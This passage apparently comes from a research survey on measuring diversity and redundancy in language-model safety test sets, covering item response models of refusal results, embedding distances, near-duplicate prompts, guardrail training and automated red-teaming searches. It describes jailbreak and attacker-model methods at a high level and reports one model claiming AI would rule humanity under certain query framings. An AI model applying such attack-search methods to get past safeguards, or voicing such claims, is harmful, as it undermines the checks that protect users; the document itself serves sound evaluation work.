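P = σ( Σₖ aⱼₖ (θᵢₖ − bⱼₖ) )

where θᵢₖ is the model's ability on scale k, bⱼₖ is the item's difficulty on that scale, aⱼₖ is how strongly the item depends on it, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. They fitted several versions to 80% of the results and used them to predict the rest. The last column below converts their error measure into the typical probability that a version gave to what actually happened.

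| How the items are grouped | Prediction error (log-loss) | Typical probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One scale for everything (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three scales, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven scales, by harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The three types are direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Grouping the items by type predicts the results almost exactly as well as grouping them by harm. Copyright requests form their own group in both versions and account for much of the improvement, probably because reproducing a text depends on having memorised it. But when the audit removed the copyright items, separate scales for direct requests and scenarios still predicted the results slightly better than a single scale (0.278 against 0.293).

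For any two harms other than copyright, models' abilities on the two scales generally have a correlation of about 0.65 to 0.85, so a model that refuses requests about cybercrime will probably refuse requests for misinformation too. A builder could therefore add many new harms to a test set and learn little about which models are safer overall. These results depend on two judge models and a strict pass mark, and many of the 81 models come from the same few developers.

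The audit did not use embeddings, so it can't show whether prompts that are close together elicit similar behaviour. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, examined this question for whole categories of harm. They embedded responses from 82 models and calculated how far apart the models' responses were within each of 11 harm categories. Two categories count as similar in behaviour if the distances between models form a similar pattern in both.

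They then measured the distance between the average prompt embeddings of the categories and compared these distances with the behavioural ones. The correlation was 0.649, so categories with similar meanings tend to separate the models in similar ways. This is moderate support for embeddings, but it rests on only 55 pairs of categories and doesn't cover individual prompts within a category. The behavioural distances also depend on a text encoder. Comparing answers to the same prompt should remove most of the effect of topic, but a model's habitual style could still affect the distances.

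Helm and colleagues also found that harmless prompts predicted a model's overall vulnerability about as well as the median harmful category. They conclude that their method captures a general tendency rather than weaknesses specific to one harm. This conclusion fits the high correlations in the HarmBench audit.

*Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) cites earlier work which found that people's answers to two questionnaire items correlate more when a language model rates the items as similar in meaning. The paper warns that similar items may produce similar answers even if they are meant to measure different traits. A safety tester has the same problem if two prompts get the same refusal because they share a phrase.

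### How much a near-duplicate costs

How much near-duplicates weaken a test set also depends on how similar the responses to them are. Golchin and Wetter treat each group of duplicates as a single malicious intent and argue that a model's response to one member is enough to judge the whole group. *FUSE* makes a similar assumption when it counts its 200 queries as 162, and it uses that count to estimate that intervals ignoring the duplicates are too narrow by a factor of 1.11. But if all members of a group get the same response, that factor is too small, because a large group then has a large influence on the average.

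The 48 queries in groups with more than one member form ten groups, of 12, 9, 7, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. If the queries in each group always succeed or fail together, the effective number of queries is

n² / Σg² = 200² / 486 = 82

where g is the size of each group and the 152 queries without a duplicate count as groups of one. The intervals should then be 1.56 times as wide. More generally, if two results from the same group have a correlation of r, the factor is √(1 + 1.43r). It is 1 if near-duplicates behave independently, 1.31 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.56 if they behave identically. The published 1.11 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.16.

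To estimate r, a builder has to run the duplicates on some models and see how often their results agree, because a similarity threshold can't determine it. The earlier experiment with reworded requests suggests that r is usually below 1, since rewording sometimes turned a safe response into an unsafe one. But those rewordings changed far more of the text than the differences between near-duplicates, so the experiment probably understates how similarly models respond to near-duplicates.

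### Does more varied data train a better guardrail?

If embedding distance identified useful variety, a guardrail model should learn more from a spread-out training set than from a concentrated one of the same size. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) asked whether guardrails need diverse data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples from WildGuardMix, each with a written explanation of why the content was harmful or harmless. A guardrail trained on 500 random examples came within 3% of one trained on the full set.

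The amount of training changed along with the variety, so this result doesn't establish that variety hardly matters. The table gives the average F1 score on several safety benchmarks.

| Training examples | Passes through the data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.774 |
| 500 (average of four random sets) | 5 | 0.746 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 (average of four random sets) | 5 | 0.840 |
| Full set | 5 | 0.841 |

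Five passes through 500 examples gave a worse guardrail than no fine-tuning. Fifty passes through 500 examples, which is as much training as five passes through 5,000, closed most of the gap. So the small sets did badly mainly because the model hadn't trained for long enough, and repeating examples did surprisingly little harm.

The experiment is weaker evidence about diversity as measured by embeddings. A random sample of 500 has, on average, the same mean pairwise distance and mixture of harms as the full set, so it is smaller but not more concentrated. A direct test would compare several sets of 500, some spread out and some clustered, with the same number of passes and the same balance of harmful and harmless examples. GRAID's classifier gains don't provide this comparison, because its geometric stage also doubled the data.

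Sreedhar and colleagues also tried choosing examples by the guardrail's own behaviour. They ran a trained guardrail four times on each example and found that it was right every time on 85% of them. They added copies of the examples it got right only two or three times, then trained it again. The F1 score rose from 0.841 to 0.848, a small gain that may come partly from the extra training.

Experiments with automated attackers give more support to variety, though not necessarily to distance. *Active Attacks* trained one model to refuse its own attacks and another to refuse those from GFlowNets, then tested each model on the attacks the other had been trained to refuse. The first model blocked the GFlowNets attacks, while about 30% of the *Active Attacks* prompts got past the second. The GFlowNets prompts had relatively high cosine distances but were concentrated in a few categories, so their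 distance did not make them adequate training data. The two sets of attacks may also have differed in strength, which would affect the comparison. The earlier DiveR-CT result, in which a more varied set of attacks produced a more resistant model, has the same limitation.

### Counting labelled harms

The obvious alternative to measuring distance is to list harms and count how many the test set includes. Rewarding an attacker for filling named categories works on the same principle. Both methods miss harms that aren't on the list, but a reader can check any of the labels.

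Most benchmarks cover only known kinds of risk. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues counted, 170 test only risks defined in advance, and 33 search for new examples of risks people already understand. Only 72 state which risks they leave out. Distance has an advantage here because it doesn't need a list of risks. A prompt far from every labelled example may belong to a missing category, which a person can check by reading it.

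Harm labels also vary in how consistently they identify a weakness. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their 13 models by how unsafe they were in each harm category of each benchmark. If "privacy" means the same thing everywhere, the privacy rankings from two benchmarks should agree more closely than the rankings for privacy and other harms within one benchmark. Only four of ten categories passed this test. Rankings agreed more closely for concrete harms such as fraud and adult content than for privacy, political campaigning and hate. Differences in scoring may explain some of this, but a test set that covers "privacy" by one benchmark's definition may still miss weaknesses that another would reveal.

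### Asking whether two prompts want the same thing

A person or a model can instead compare two prompts directly and judge whether they ask for the same thing. They don't need a list of harms to do this, so they can recognise a new one. But their judgement depends on the question they are given, because A and D both request fake reviews but would hurt different people. For counting harms, a useful question might be whether a full answer to one prompt would also serve the purpose of the other. By that standard, A, B and C are the same request and D is new.

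Having the judge check every pair is hard in practice, because a set of 1,000 prompts has 499,500 pairs. A builder may instead use an encoder to pick the closest pairs and have the judge check only those. This would miss duplicates where one prompt is a plain request and the other is a heavily disguised version of it, because the encoder places them far apart. Also checking a random sample of distant pairs would show roughly how many of these duplicates there are.

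Some measures that sound like judgements of meaning are embedding distances under another name. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, report the "semantic entropy" of a model's harmful outputs, which is meant to count meanings instead of wordings. The formula is

semantic entropy = −Σ pₘ ln pₘ

where pₘ is the share of outputs with meaning m. To decide which outputs share a meaning, they embed them with an encoder called bge-m3 and group nearby embeddings automatically. If the encoder separates two paraphrases, they count as two meanings. A high correlation between semantic entropy and embedding distance would therefore show mainly that two encoders agree.

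### Letting natural queries suggest the categories

Another approach discovers categories from the questions people ask. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to describe a category of query and another to write realistic queries that fit it. The target model answers them, and a third model scores how badly each answer breaks a stated principle, such as not being sexist. The search then moves towards categories with high average scores.

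In tests on seven models and 12 principles, the search found categories where the models behaved worse than in those found by random sampling with the same number of queries. Many were combinations that the team had not anticipated. For example, one model was far more likely to say that AI would come to rule humanity when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. A harm taxonomy is unlikely to have an entry for that combination. An embedding might reflect the change of language, but distance alone wouldn't show that the combination causes the failure.

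The categories and queries in this approach are modelled on public collections of real conversations, so it may miss kinds of misuse that are rare or haven't appeared yet. It is also designed to favour innocent-looking queries, which makes it a poor way to find new jailbreaks. And it can only find violations that the scoring model can detect.

### Measuring closeness by models' responses

Response-based measures come closest to capturing what a tester means by a new failure, because they count two prompts as similar only if models treat them alike. They require running a set of models, and the result can depend on which models are used. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) defines the similarity of two test items by a model's predictions instead of their text. It found that on many benchmarks, these similarities were largely consistent across models from the same family, but this doesn't guarantee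 that a prompt that is redundant for one family is redundant for another.

More seriously for safety work, these measures rely on differences between models. If every model complies with a harmful request, the scores for that request don't vary, so its correlation with any other prompt is undefined. A method that keeps only the prompts that separate models would discard it, even though it may be the most important prompt in the set. A harm that only one model helps with is also easy to miss, because one result among 81 barely affects a correlation.

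Two prompts can also get similar responses for a trivial reason. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) examines this on a reasoning benchmark, using results from 1,348 models. It takes the ten nearest neighbours of each item, as measured by the models' results, and checks whether they tend to have the same correct answer, such as "Yes". The measure is

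A = (O − N) / (1 − N)

where O is the observed share of neighbours with the same answer and N is the share to expect if the answers were shuffled. A value of 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement.

Someone building a safety test set could run the same check with harm labels, framing labels, and labels for any word that might trigger an automatic refusal. Suppose 60% of a prompt's neighbours share its harm label, compared with 50% if the labels were shuffled. A is then 0.2. If 90% share its trigger word, again compared with 50%, A is 0.8, and the apparent similarity in behaviour probably comes more from that word than from the harm.
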